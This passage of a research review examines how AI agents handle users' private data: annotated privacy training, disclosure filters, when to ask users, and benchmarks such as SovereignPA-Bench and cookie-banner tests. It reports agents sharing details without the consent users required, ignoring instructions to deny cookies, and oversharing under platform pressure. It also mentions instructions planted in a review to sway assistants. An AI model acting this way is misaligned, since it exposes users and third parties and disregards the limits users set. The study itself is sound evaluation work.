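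In one scenario, an aid worker tells an agent to email a logistics officer a list of the households that need urgent food rations, with family sizes and registration numbers. One response sends exactly that, while the other adds children's malnutrition measurements and a mother's symptoms. The annotator marked the second as a leak and preferred the first because "it only shares operational data".

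### From annotations to a reward

During training, the model writes four new responses to each scenario. A judge compares every pair in both orders, because models can favor whichever response comes first. It scores each comparison from −2 to +2, depending on which response is better and by how much. A response's reward is its average score against the other three. For example, if it scores 2, 1 and 0 against them, its reward is 1.

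The judge's prompt includes the two responses that people annotated, along with their labels and explanations. The judge can therefore apply a comment about malnutrition data to a new email that words the disclosure differently. Its instructions describe the annotations as guidance that may be wrong. The researchers subtract up to 4 points from very short responses to stop the model from avoiding leaks by writing almost nothing.

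The judge is a frozen copy of the small model being trained, so the improvement can't come from copying a stronger model. Without the annotations, these small models predicted people's preferences correctly only 43% to 52% of the time, and using them as judges without annotations made the trained model worse. Most of the useful training signal evidently comes from the annotations.

The researchers also tried a reward model trained on people's preferences and leak labels. It predicted preferences with 77% to 83% accuracy, but didn't see the annotations for the scenario it was scoring.

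### How much the training helped

The table shows results on the 200 test scenarios without a privacy prompt. A "clean" response neither leaks sensitive information nor omits something useful.

| Model and training | Leaked | Omitted | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 4B, untrained | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Nemotron 4B, CI-RL | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| Nemotron 4B, trained reward model | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
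| Nemotron 4B, judge with annotations | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 63.0% | 49.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, judge with annotations | 40.8% | 51.9% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 74.6% | 41.2% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3 8B, judge with annotations | 41.2% | 48.8% | 28.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1% | 10.8% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% | 18.3% | 63.2% |

Training with the annotations roughly halved Nemotron's leaks without increasing its omissions. For Qwen3 8B, omissions rose by 7.6 points, so it achieved some of its privacy gain by becoming less useful. Using the trained reward model with Nemotron led to the same problem, probably because the researchers had left omission labels out of the reward model's training.

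The trained Nemotron leaked less often than Claude Opus 4.7, but it omitted something useful in about half of its responses, and two thirds of them had at least one fault. Such a small model would need much more improvement before it could act as a reliable proxy. The researchers didn't train any model larger than 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show how much a stronger model would gain from the same training.

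The comparison with CI-RL also favors *PrivacyAlign* because its training and test scenarios came from the same process, while CI-RL used its own dataset. Training a model on *PrivacyAlign*'s scenarios with CI-RL's string-matching reward would show how much of the difference comes from the reward.

The trained models also improved on two benchmarks that weren't used to train them. On PrivacyLens, Nemotron's leakage fell from 49.3% to 38.3%, while its helpfulness rose from 1.91 to 2.06 out of 3. But leakage for the two Qwen models fell by only 2.1 and 2.4 points, compared with 22 and 33 points on *PrivacyAlign*'s test. Faulty PrivacyLens labels may hide some of the improvement, since they count a model as leaking when it sends the fertility clinic what the clinic asked for.

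CIMemories tests whether an assistant uses stored facts about a user appropriately. On this test, all three models disclosed fewer private facts, by 1.4 to 8.0 points, and included more of the relevant facts. GPT-5.5 supplied the test's labels, and some are questionable. For example, it labeled a job applicant's past violation of medication rules as something the applicant must tell a prospective employer.

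### What the annotators' disagreement means

Two annotators who judged the same response agreed on whether it leaked 78.4% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

*κ* = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Here *o* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Annotators marked about 57.6% of the training responses as leaks. Two people who marked leaks at random at that rate would agree 0.576² + 0.424² = 51% of the time, so kappa is (0.784 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.56.

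Agreement on omissions is similar at 75.8%, but kappa is only 0.12. Annotators marked omissions in 16.5% of responses, so they would agree about 72% of the time by chance. They also didn't see the tool records or memories, which made it hard to notice anything that both responses had left out. The training signal is therefore much better at identifying oversharing than excessive withholding.

Disagreement between people limits how well a single norm can fit individuals. If every response divides people to about the same degree, 78.4% agreement between two people implies a split of roughly 88 to 12, and a model that always gave the majority's verdict would match 88% of individual judgments. If the disagreement is concentrated in responses that split people evenly, the same model would match only 78%. Better training can't raise this limit. Disagreement may be greater in daily use, because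 the filters removed pairs in which the model judges didn't agree on a leak, and all the annotators had degrees and spoke fluent English.

Annotators can disagree because a scenario is ambiguous, even if they share the same values. In one scenario, an annotator objected that an agent had copied a school nurse into an email about a child's vision test. But the nurse had asked for medical clearance, so another annotator could reasonably have seen no problem. *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts* (Yi et al., 2025) found that clarifying ambiguous details improved models' privacy judgments, by up to 13.3% in precision and 22.3% in recall. More context might also reduce disagreement between people.

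Annotations also help model judges agree with each other. In *PrivacyAlign*, showing annotations to four commercial models raised the average kappa between them on leaks from 0.47 to 0.71. Their agreement with the researchers' own labels also rose, from 0.45 to 0.54, though that comparison covered only 30 scenarios. This suggests that the models weren't just making the same mistakes because they had seen the same annotations.

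### Testing a trained model in a shared workplace

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested the trained Nemotron in a setting it had not been trained for. Its 265 scenarios involve teams that share an AI system at work. To schedule a meeting, for example, the system needs the time an employee is unavailable (10 to 11), but not the reason (a medical appointment). Every task has a correct solution that uses only appropriate information.

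The researchers tried three arrangements, all with a strong privacy instruction. In the first, one agent had every user's information. In the other two, each user had an agent, and the agents communicated either through a coordinator or directly with each other.

| Arrangement | Model | Inappropriate items shared | Needed facts gathered | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Trained Nemotron 4B | 76.2% | 75.1% | 37.0% |
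| One agent | GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.8% | 97.0% | 73.7% |
| Coordinator | Trained Nemotron 4B | 1.3% | 2.4% | 21.3% |
| Coordinator | GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 58.9% | 45.9% |
| Direct contact | Trained Nemotron 4B | 5.7% | 16.5% | 31.5% |
| Direct contact | GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.2% | 53.9% | 59.3% |

*An item counts as shared if it appeared in any of three runs.*

With one agent, the trained model passed on most of the information it should have left out. Its low rates of doing so in the other arrangements don't show good judgment, because it gathered almost none of the facts the task needed. With a coordinator, Nemotron's agents exchanged about as many messages as GPT-5.6 Sol's but shared hardly any useful information.

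The test shows that privacy training on messages didn't make a 4B model safe in a shared workplace. It doesn't show that the training had no effect, because it compares Nemotron with a much larger model, not with its own untrained version. Gupta and colleagues think Nemotron probably performed poorly because it is small. The task also differed from the training, since *PrivacyAlign* trained the model to write a final message to a recipient, whereas *PiSAs* measures what agents pass on while they collect information. Two researchers worked on both projects, so rivalry is an unlikely explanation for the result.

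Larger models had trouble with the same distinction. As a single agent, GPT-5.6 Sol shared only 0.2% of personal details unrelated to the task, but 35.7% of private details attached to a fact needed for the task, such as the medical reason for an absence. Training would have to teach a model to separate the needed fact from the private details, which is harder than recognizing a sensitive topic.

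### Training the model or filtering its data

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and filter the data it receives. In AirGapAgent, which Bagdasarian and colleagues proposed in 2024, one model selects the user data that the task requires, and a second model, which deals with the third party, sees only that selection. Even if the third party manipulates the second model, it can't disclose data it never received. However, the first model has to predict what the task will need.

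PrivacyChecker, the filter introduced in *Privacy in Action*, examines what the agent is about to send. It describes each disclosure by the five parameters of contextual integrity, then decides whether to allow it. Microsoft reports that the filter reduced GPT-4o's leakage on PrivacyLens from 33.1% to 8.3%. In a live version of the test, where OpenAI's o3 used real email and note-taking tools, leakage fell from 24.3% to 6.7% on workflows with two tools and from 28.6% to 16.7% on workflows with three.

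Gupta and colleagues tested PrivacyChecker and another filter, Privasis, on GPT-5.6 Sol as a single agent.

| Filter | Inappropriate items shared | Needed facts gathered | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 97.0% | 73.7% |
| PrivacyChecker | 6.2% | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Privasis, brief instructions | 5.9% | 74.6% | 43.1% |
| Privasis, task-specific rules | 6.0% | 73.2% | 65.7% |

PrivacyChecker removed about a fifth of the facts the task needed, yet the system made correct decisions about as often as before. The filters helped much less when several agents shared the work. When the agents were in direct contact, PrivacyChecker reduced inappropriate sharing only from 9.2% to 8.4%, while correct decisions fell from 59.3% to 44.4%. The filter tests used only a sample of the scenarios, so small differences are weak evidence.

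Cheng and colleagues argue for training because filters need careful design for each setting and can expose private data in their intermediate reasoning. A filter's performance also depends on the model that runs it. In their tests, 1-2-3 Check, an existing pipeline of checking agents, raised Llama 3.1 8B's leakage from 9.7% to 21.1%, though it also made the responses more helpful. But they acknowledge that a trained model still needs other safeguards, and that developers can't apply their method to closed models whose weights they don't control.

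For a proxy built today on a strong commercial model, the evidence favors a filter. It works without access to the model's weights, and a developer can inspect or replace it. Filtering and training can also be combined. Privasis is itself a 4B model trained to remove private details from text, and a model that overshares less leaves less for a filter to catch.

### Why a trained norm can't replace personalization

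Training on many people's judgments teaches a model general privacy norms, but not what a particular user wants. Flemings and colleagues found that GPT-5 predicted individuals' answers about smart speakers far better from their own past decisions than from general norms. Better norms might have narrowed that gap, but a model relying on them alone would still have given everyone the same answer to the same request.

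*PrivacyAlign* acknowledges that people may hold different privacy norms, and that combining their judgments into one reward can erase legitimate disagreement. Training on legal rules, as *Context Reasoner* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) does for privacy and safety compliance, has the same limitation. A filter such as PrivacyChecker is easier to adapt because it accepts extra rules such as "keep phone number private".

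The norm is still useful as a default for new users and for requests unlike anything in the user's history. But training could make the default too strong. Someone who is open about their therapy may want their manager to know why they are away on Thursdays, and a model trained to withhold health information might refuse to say. *PrivacyAlign*'s tests can't detect this because they score responses against the annotators' judgments. Researchers could check by giving the model a user's past decisions and comparing how well it follows them before and after training.

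Norms also matter because agents hold data about people other than their users. The aid worker's past choices might show how freely she shares her own medical information, but the families waiting for rations never asked her or her agent to decide what to share about them. An agent that learned only from her choices would have no basis for protecting the families' privacy.

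## When the proxy should ask, and whether people can check it

A proxy that has learned general norms and its user's preferences will still receive requests that neither settles. It can then ask the user instead of deciding itself whether to share. But each question takes some of the attention the proxy was supposed to save, and asking helps only if the user's answer is better than the proxy's would have been.

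### The costs of sharing, withholding and asking

Let *p* be the probability that the user would approve a disclosure if they considered it properly. Suppose a wrong disclosure costs *s*, a wrong refusal costs *w* and a question costs *q*. If the user always answers correctly, the expected costs are:

- Share: (1 − *p*) × *s*
- Withhold: *p* × *w*
- Ask: *q*

The proxy should choose the option with the lowest expected loss. Sharing has a lower expected loss than asking when *p* is above 1 − *q*/*s*, and withholding has a lower expected loss than asking when *p* is below *q*/*w*. Between those two thresholds, the proxy should ask.

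Suppose a wrong disclosure does 20 units of harm, a wrong refusal 2 and a question 1. To minimize expected harm, the proxy should share when the probability that sharing is right is above 95%, withhold when it is below 50%, and ask in between.

| Chance the user would approve | Cost of sharing | Cost of withholding | Cost of asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.4 | 1.96 | 1 | Share |
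| 80% | 4 | 1.6 | 1 | Ask |
| 30% | 14 | 0.6 | 1 | Withhold |

The proxy should ask in fewer cases as the penalty for asking rises. In this example, once that penalty exceeds about 1.8, the proxy should never ask. It should share if it is more than 91% sure that sharing is right, and withhold otherwise. The thresholds also depend on the data. If wrongly giving a stranger the user's home address carries a penalty of 200, the proxy should be 99.5% sure before sharing it without asking.

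These numbers are only illustrations, and a designer would have to estimate the downsides for each kind of data. The underlying idea predates language models. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) traces it to Horvitz, who argued that automated agents should weigh the expected downsides of acting against those of deferring to the user.

A study by Pochampally and colleagues gives some idea of what makes a wrong action serious. Twenty computer science students used the OpenClaw agent for five tasks and rated each from 1 to 5. They trusted the agent least (3.10) and most wanted to approve its actions (4.65) when it emailed a professor. Checking a final assignment before submission had higher stakes but didn't provoke the same reaction. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people react most strongly to actions that are irreversible and visible to others. The study is too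 small, and its tasks too different, to establish this, but disclosures to a third party are usually both.

Some students were unhappy even when the email was good, because the agent had sent it without showing it to them. The researchers call this "delegation regret". A designer who counts only bad outcomes would miss it.

### Does the model know when it is unsure?

The thresholds work only if the proxy's estimate of *p* is accurate. A model is well calibrated if users approve about 95% of the requests to which it assigns a 95% chance of approval. Suppose a model assigns a 98% chance to a group of requests, but the user would approve only 80% of them. The proxy will share the data without asking, with an average loss of 4, compared with a loss of 1 for asking.

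In their study of app permissions, Groschupp and colleagues measured a model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its decision while generating it, and compared this with the share of participants who had made the same decision. GPT-4o tended to be more confident when more participants agreed with it (a correlation of 0.51), but GPT-4.1's confidence was unrelated to agreement (−0.02). GPT-4.1 was almost always confident, averaging 97.0% compared with GPT-4o's 86.5%, yet it matched the majority more often. A model that makes better decisions may therefore be worse at recognizing when to ask the user.

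Because GPT-4o's scores correlate with agreement among participants (0.51), a designer with enough data could convert them into more realistic probabilities. The correlation doesn't make the scores well calibrated, though, and agreement among participants is only a rough substitute for what one user wants.

The researchers then tested different confidence thresholds on the personalized GPT-4o. In one setting, the model could approve a request only at 100% confidence but could deny one at 50%. It decided 64.3% of requests and never approved anything the participant had refused, but 30% of its decisions were wrongful denials.

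This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the system would have had to ask the user before almost every approval. The model's preferred answer out of two always has a probability of at least 50%, so this setting enforces every denial. The study's other figures imply that about 65% of the model's decisions were denials, so nearly all the requests it decided here without asking must have been denials.

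That may still be a sensible policy. The table applies the costs from the earlier example to these results, treating each participant's own decision as correct.

| Policy | Wrong approvals | Wrong denials | Questions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let GPT-4o decide everything | 10.4 | 19.2 | 0 | 246 |
| Ask about everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Deny everything | 0 | 44 | 0 | 88 |
| Enforce denials, ask about the rest | 0 | 19.3 | 35.7 | 74 |

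*Figures are per 100 requests.*

Asking before approvals has the lowest expected loss here, but only slightly lower than denying everything. A better estimate of *p* would let the proxy approve more requests without asking. For now, a cautious proxy still has to ask often. The permission assistant of Wu and colleagues would have had to ask about three quarters of requests if it had acted only on its high-confidence predictions.

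### Designs that escalate

Freiberger's Privacy Guardian Agent, the proposed agent for consent banners, would judge its own reliability from the model's uncertainty or from whether its answers are consistent. It would cite passages from the privacy policy to support its interpretation. If it couldn't work out what a site does with the user's data, it would ask the user, explaining what was uncertain and why that mattered to them. Users could also review the reasons for any automatic decision and override it.

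Freiberger reports no test of the design, so there is no evidence yet of how often such an agent would ask or whether people would read its reasons. Reviewing decisions afterwards also comes too late for data that a site has already collected.

Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026) built and tested PrivacyFlow, a system that can execute an agent's plan, block it or consult the user. Before the agent acts, PrivacyFlow rates how sensitive each piece of data is, estimates what each recipient already knows, and considers what the recipient could infer by combining the data with that knowledge. In a pilot study without this system, for example, an agent sent a manager an agenda that mentioned "remediation actions", which implied that the manager was the subject of a confidential audit. PrivacyFlow tries to remove such details or make them less specific, and consults the user if doubt remains.

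The researchers tested it on 986 sequences of four to eight tasks involving email, calendars and notes. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of sequences with no detected privacy violation rose from 37.8% to 68.8%, while usefulness fell slightly.

PrivacyFlow consulted the user on 3.1% of steps with Gemini 3.8 Flash, 25.3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 89.4% with GPT-5.4, even though the models had nearly the same instructions. A designer therefore can't assume that a rule for weighing risk against usefulness will produce a particular number of questions.

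Staab and colleagues also recalculated the results, counting every consultation that the user approved as respecting privacy. This raised GPT-5.4's share of sequences that were both useful and free of violations from 69.9% to 98.2%. Under this scoring, an agent could do almost perfectly by asking about every step if the user always said yes. The "user" was another language model, which approved most of what it saw, and the researchers acknowledge that real people may respond differently.

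Asking also can't prevent a violation that the system fails to detect, because the system then has no reason to ask. In a sample of 200 failures with Gemini 3.8 Flash, 90% began in the initial risk assessment or the planning stage. In one case, the system treated a customs broker's broad request for technical specifications as permission to send a secret formula.

### Do people notice what an agent discloses?

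Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, tested whether people catch disclosures they wouldn't want. They gave each of 300 Americans one of six situations from PrivacyLens, such as advising a friend about a job while knowing of another candidate's traumatic experience. Participants wrote their own message, read one by an AI agent, and then said whether they preferred their own, preferred the agent's or thought both were good.

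The researchers mentioned privacy only after participants had chosen. They then listed the sensitive items in the agent's message and asked how harmful disclosing each one would be. This let them measure leakage by each participant's own standard, as the share of items appearing in a message out of all those the participant considered harmful to disclose.

Participants' own messages disclosed 15.7% of these items on average. The messages they chose disclosed 38.4% if "both good" counts as keeping their own message, and 55.0% if it counts as accepting the agent's. The higher figure is probably closer to real use, where users who don't object let the agent's draft go out. 48% of participants preferred the agent's message or thought both were good. Only 28.3% kept their own and gave privacy as a reason, and the others mostly judged the messages on qualities such as tone.

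The researchers chose cases in which the agent had disclosed every listed item, so these figures don't estimate how often agents leak. Participants also rated the harm after the researchers had drawn their attention to privacy, which may have made the disclosures seem worse. On the other hand, writing their own message first may have made participants more careful than ordinary users.

No exact replication seems to have appeared, but Yan's 2026 study tested a similar check with more direct questions. Each question described the action in plain language, including any data, recipient or amount involved. One group of participants decided every action, another had a model's help, and a third group of 35 people set standing rules in advance. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or accessing private information.

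| Who made the decisions | Questions per person | Excess actions blocked | Approved reading private messages when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | 18.0 | 59.6% | 35% |
| A model, which escalated some actions | 10.0 | 53.9% | 43% |
| The participant's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 74% |

People who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they then approved two thirds of the excess actions they saw. The 74% is somewhat misleading because it excludes people who had already chosen "never" for private information, but the lower share of excess actions blocked includes everyone. Participants in all three groups still felt about equally in control.

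People can also feel confident in their checking even when they have missed a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an agent on programming tasks and often felt highly confident even though they had missed defects that caused no visible error. Checking code is a different skill from checking a disclosure, but in both cases a fluent, complete-looking result can hide the problem.

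### Asking only about risky messages

An agent can make the check easier by asking less often. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested this with 450 Americans. Participants provided real personal information, and an agent then represented them in a simulated chat with colleagues or relatives. The information included things they didn't want the others in the chat to know.

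For 150 participants, the agent had access to all of this information, and its messages included at least one item they had marked as private. It asked for approval before every message, only when a separate model detected sensitive information, or never.

Asking only about risky messages improved how these participants felt about the agent. They rated their privacy concern 0.79 points lower and their trust 0.49 points higher than participants whose agent always asked. They also felt more in control, even though they approved fewer messages. The effect on what the agent disclosed was much less encouraging.

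| When the agent asked | Noticed sensitive information | Noticed and removed at least one item |
|---|---|---|
| Before every message | 31 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| When it detected a risk | 34 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Never | 29 of 50 | Not possible |

Zhang and colleagues emphasize that asking selectively helped people notice leaks, but only three more people noticed them. Slightly fewer people removed anything, so there is no sign that the design reduced disclosure. Getting about the same result with fewer questions is still an improvement, but it doesn't justify the additional trust.

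The effect on attitudes also depended on what personal information the agent had. The reported results imply that when it had none, privacy concern was about one point *higher* with selective asking than with constant asking. This may be because the agent had nothing sensitive to detect, so participants mostly watched it speak for them.

Selective asking also works only as well as the detector. The one in this study, which used GPT-4o, raised just three false alarms in 2,250 messages but missed 61 of the messages that contained private information, or about 16%. In a later test, DeepSeek V4 Flash missed only about 4%, although one in ten of its warnings was false. That is a better balance for a privacy proxy. If a leak is given a weight of 20 and an unnecessary question a weight of 1, GPT-4o's errors would total about 325 for every 100 sensitive messages, compared with about 95 for DeepSeek's.

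### When trust leads to over-delegation

Trust affects how much people delegate. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults about tasks they might give to an AI agent. People who trusted the agent more wanted more automation. Privacy concern made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for other factors. Many participants wanted the agent to do most of the work while they kept the final say.

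These were stated preferences about imagined tasks. But if people behave the same way in practice, a design that raises trust without reducing disclosure will encourage users to delegate more decisions than the agent's reliability justifies.

Interviews and surveys from 2026 suggest how people could delegate too much to privacy agents. In Xu and Li's survey, the three most popular agents all acted with partial or full autonomy, and one participant expected an agent to "minimize human errors". Two designs that only informed or advised the user received the lowest ratings for effectiveness. Other participants wanted human supervision, or worried about relying on a single agent that someone could hack. Because participants saw only storyboards, the results show a willingness to delegate but not that people delegate too much.

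In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents at work and surveyed 115 more. How closely they checked an agent depended on how much they trusted it, how important the task was and how much time they had. The researchers warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference, so a proxy shouldn't treat every past approval as a precedent.

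Salerno and colleagues also recommend letting users distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. If a user won't give a restaurant their phone number, the proxy can't tell from a simple "no" whether they would be happy to give an email address or don't want to share any contact details.

### How an unreliable check changes the rule

The original rule assumed that users always answer correctly. Suppose instead that they wrongly approve a share *e* of the disclosures they would refuse on reflection. The expected cost of asking is then

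*q* + (1 − *p*) × *e* × *s*

The experiments suggest that *e* could be large. Participants in the 2024 study chose messages containing 38% to 55% of the items they considered harmful. In the autonomy experiment, 40% to 44% of those who could edit the agent's messages didn't notice and remove any private information. The table shows how the example changes if *e* is 40%, and also if the loss from a wrong refusal is 10 instead of 2.

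| | Wrong refusal costs 2 | Wrong refusal costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| User always answers correctly | Ask from 50% to 95% | Ask from 10% to 95% |
| User wrongly approves 40% | Ask from 90% to 92% | Ask from 50% to 92% |

*Percentages are the chance that the user would approve the disclosure on reflection.*

When refusing does little harm, asking an unreliable user is almost pointless, and at an error rate of about 45% it is never the best choice. Participants in both experiments were reviewing whole messages, so a direct question about one piece of data might produce fewer errors. However, 35% of Yan's participants who decided every action themselves still let the assistant read their private messages when it asked directly, though some may really have been willing. Unnecessary questions probably also make later answers less reliable, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment made more errors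 as the number of questions increased.

The proxy has more reason to ask the user when a refusal would do real harm. If a clinic needs part of the user's medical history before it will book an urgent appointment, the proxy should ask. If a shop requests a date of birth and the proxy is unsure whether to share it, it would do better to withhold the date and record the refusal where the user can reverse it later.

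## What happens when websites and platforms press for data

In most of the tests described so far, the third party asks for data, gives its real purpose and accepts the agent's answer. Real services often have reasons to collect more data than they need, and they can design their forms to get it, for example by labeling an optional field "recommended" or hiding a page until the visitor fills something in. Tests without this pressure therefore overstate how well an agent will protect its user.

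In *SovereignPA-Bench*, Liu (2026) tested 17 language models on booking forms. With an ordinary form, the models sent the provider a detail it didn't need in 2.4% of episodes. When the form had two extra fields labeled "recommended", they did so in 58%. Someone who tested the models only on the ordinary form would conclude that they almost never overshare.

### Changing one thing at a time

SovereignPA-Bench simulates an assistant that books and buys things for its user. Liu published the first version in July 2026 and later rebuilt it from scratch. The figures here come from the rebuilt version, which has 192 situations in 16 domains, such as flights, apartments and doctor's appointments. The agent receives the user's request, a dated record of past preferences, 12 personal details and standing instructions. The standing instructions are to pick the cheapest option that meets the user's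 requirements, stay within a budget, share only what the service needs, and ask before sharing two named details. In one hotel booking, those two details are the user's phone number and health insurance number.

The agent chooses from six options, fills in a form, confirms the order and reports back. The platform and the user are both simple programs, so they respond consistently. Each situation has a plain version and nine variants that each change one thing, such as extra fields in the form or a "Sponsored" label on a more expensive option. Because everything else stays the same, Liu can attribute a consistent difference in results to that change.

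An episode counts as a success only if the agent makes the right booking, sends no unneeded details, gets the user's consent and approval where required, and reports truthfully. Success rates ranged from 2% to 82%, while a program that followed fixed rules scored 100%.

| Agent | Successful episodes | Shared a detail without required consent | Sent unneeded details on the form with extra fields |
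|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 82% | 2% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 53% | 9% | 36% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 39% | 30% | 54% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 33% | 16% | 73% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 12% | 30% | 76% |
| Rule-based program | 100% | 0% | 0% |

*Five of the 17 models. The first two columns cover all booking scenarios.*

Even the best model sent unneeded details in a quarter of the episodes with extra fields. Across all models, the share of episodes in which the agent sent something sensitive, such as a Social Security number or a health condition, rose from 1.9% to 24%.

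| Change to the plain version | Effect on success rate |
|---|---|
| Two "recommended" fields on the form | −14 points |
| Instructions to AI assistants planted in a review | −8 points |
| User undecided about a requirement | −4 points |
| Countdown and scarcity banner | −1 point |
| "Sponsored" label on a more expensive option | 0 points |
| Optional extra selected in advance | 0 points |
| User adds a requirement partway through | +10 points |

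The new requirement ruled out all but one option, which made the right choice easier to find. The last result therefore doesn't mean that agents handle changes well.

Requests for data affected the agents much more than sales tactics did. One likely reason is that the user's instructions gave an exact rule for choosing an option but only a general one for sharing data. An agent can find the cheapest suitable hotel by comparing prices, but to share "only what the service needs" it has to judge each field for itself. Liu didn't vary the instructions, so this explanation is a guess.

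The task was the same and only the form differed, so the extra fields caused the oversharing rather than merely giving agents a place to do it. But the fields came with text encouraging people to complete them, and the test can't separate the effect of that text from the effect of an empty field.

### Skipping the question

Agents most often broke the user's rules by submitting a detail that the user had told them to ask about first. This didn't depend on pressure from the platform, and it happened in 22% of the plain episodes. The service needed the detail in 97.9% of all such violations, so a test that looked only for unneeded disclosures would have missed nearly all of them.

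Liu's simulated user always agrees to share a gated detail if the service needs it, so asking wouldn't have changed what the provider received. A real user might have said no and booked elsewhere. The person whose address Muse gave to a Marketplace buyer had also expected the agent to ask first.

Liu tried four interventions on two models. A checklist of everything the benchmark measures raised success by 9 points for one model and 5 for the other. A "firewall" that hid promotional labels, reviews and optional fields from the agent raised it by 5 and 4 points. With the firewall, Gemma 4 26B overshared in 0.3% of episodes, down from 8.8%, but the firewall couldn't make the agent ask about a field the service needed. The other two interventions, one telling agents to ask more and the other telling them to ask less, had smaller effects.

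### Burden

An agent could avoid most of these failures by asking the user about everything, so Liu measures burden, the number of unnecessary questions an agent asks per episode. A question is necessary if the user is undecided about a requirement, if the service needs a detail the user wants to control, or if the price exceeds what the agent may spend without approval. Any other question adds to the burden, including one about a preference already in the agent's memory.

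A rule-based program that asked about everything also reached 100% success, but it asked 2.12 unnecessary questions per episode. The more faithful models tended to ask fewer unnecessary questions (a correlation of −0.67).

| Agent | Successful episodes | Share of necessary questions it asked | Unnecessary questions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 82% | 82% | 0.03 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 53% | 70% | 0.17 |
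| GLM 4.7 Flash | 33% | 66% | 2.44 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 12% | 23% | 2.84 |
| Program that always asks | 100% | 100% | 2.12 |

Part of this pattern comes from weak models getting stuck. About three quarters of the unnecessary questions from the smallest model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, repeated one it had already asked in the same episode, and such episodes often ran out of steps. But the correlation was still −0.61 without the two smallest Qwen models. General competence probably explains the rest. A model that reads the user's record carefully finds the preference there and doesn't need to ask, and it is also more likely to notice an instruction to ask about the phone number.

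But telling an agent to ask less doesn't necessarily make it more faithful. When Liu told two models not to bother the user, success fell by 4 points for both. The burden measure counts every question as equally annoying, and the simulated user never tires or answers carelessly. With real users, unnecessary questions could add to privacy fatigue.

### Why a rule-based program scored 100%

The successful program uses no language model. It follows the newest entry in the user's record, opens the options in order of price until one meets the requirements, asks only necessary questions and fills in only needed fields. It reads the same pages as the models and also uses a vocabulary that links users' phrases to product features. Liu included the program to check that the tasks were solvable and the scoring worked. A version that never asked questions fell to 51%.

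Its perfect score doesn't show that fixed rules would beat a language model on the real web. Liu wrote the tasks, the scoring and the program, so the program's rules match the correct answers by design. Each service in the tasks has a fixed list of details it needs, whereas a real website can make an unneeded field mandatory or use unfamiliar words for the details it needs.

The result suggests using ordinary code for rules that the user has stated exactly. If the user says to ask before sharing a phone number, a program can search each outgoing form for that number and stop the submission until the user agrees. This check should prevent most of the cases where the agent fails to ask, but it wasn't among the interventions Liu tested.

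The results also provide little evidence about the strongest agents, because Liu tested only open-weight models with reasoning turned off or set to low. Closed frontier models with full reasoning would probably do better. Liu ran each scenario once per model, and the pages were plain English text. The agents had explicit instructions about privacy, so the benchmark doesn't test whether they would work out the same norms themselves.

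*GapLeak* tested six closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, though not the newest ones. The models filled in forms that requested information the user hadn't supplied for the task but the agent could find elsewhere, such as in the user's account. The average rate of unauthorized disclosure was about 37%. People can often recognize an excessive request and leave the field blank or abandon the form, but an agent built to finish its task tends to look for something to enter. The disclosures sometimes included data about other people, such as family members or travel companions.

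Telling these agents to use only authorized sources made them much less useful. They completed only 30% of tasks, and 77% of those still involved an unauthorized disclosure. A check that removed unauthorized content just before submission eliminated more than 96% of the disclosures without lowering the completion rate any further. The check can work where the instruction fails because it examines the finished form instead of relying on the agent to restrain itself.

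### Who answers the cookie banner?

Websites use cookie banners to press agents for a decision rather than a piece of data. *Invisible Consent* (Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as agents in 24,120 trials. The agents carried out tasks such as checking the weather on mock websites, which displayed blocking cookie banners in nine designs. Agents with no privacy instructions accepted cookies in 84.5% of the trials where they responded to the banner. Agents told that they must deny all cookies still accepted them 14.4% of the time.

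| Banner design | Accepted without a privacy instruction | Accepted when told to deny all |
|---|---|---|
| No decline option | 100.0% | 46.7% |
| Boxes checked in advance | 98.7% | 37.3% |
| Manipulative wording | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| Standard banner | 92.0% | 5.2% |
| Decline button highlighted | 61.8% | 1.0% |
| "Consequence" banner | 24.6% | 2.8% |

*Six of the nine designs.*

The first figure, 84.5%, doesn't prove that agents acted against their users' wishes, because the users had expressed none. Some people would accept cookies to save time. The problem is that the agent chose without the user knowing there was a choice, and tracking systems often treat the resulting signal as permission. The 14.4% is a clearer failure, although it includes banners with no decline option. The average across the other designs is about 10.5%.

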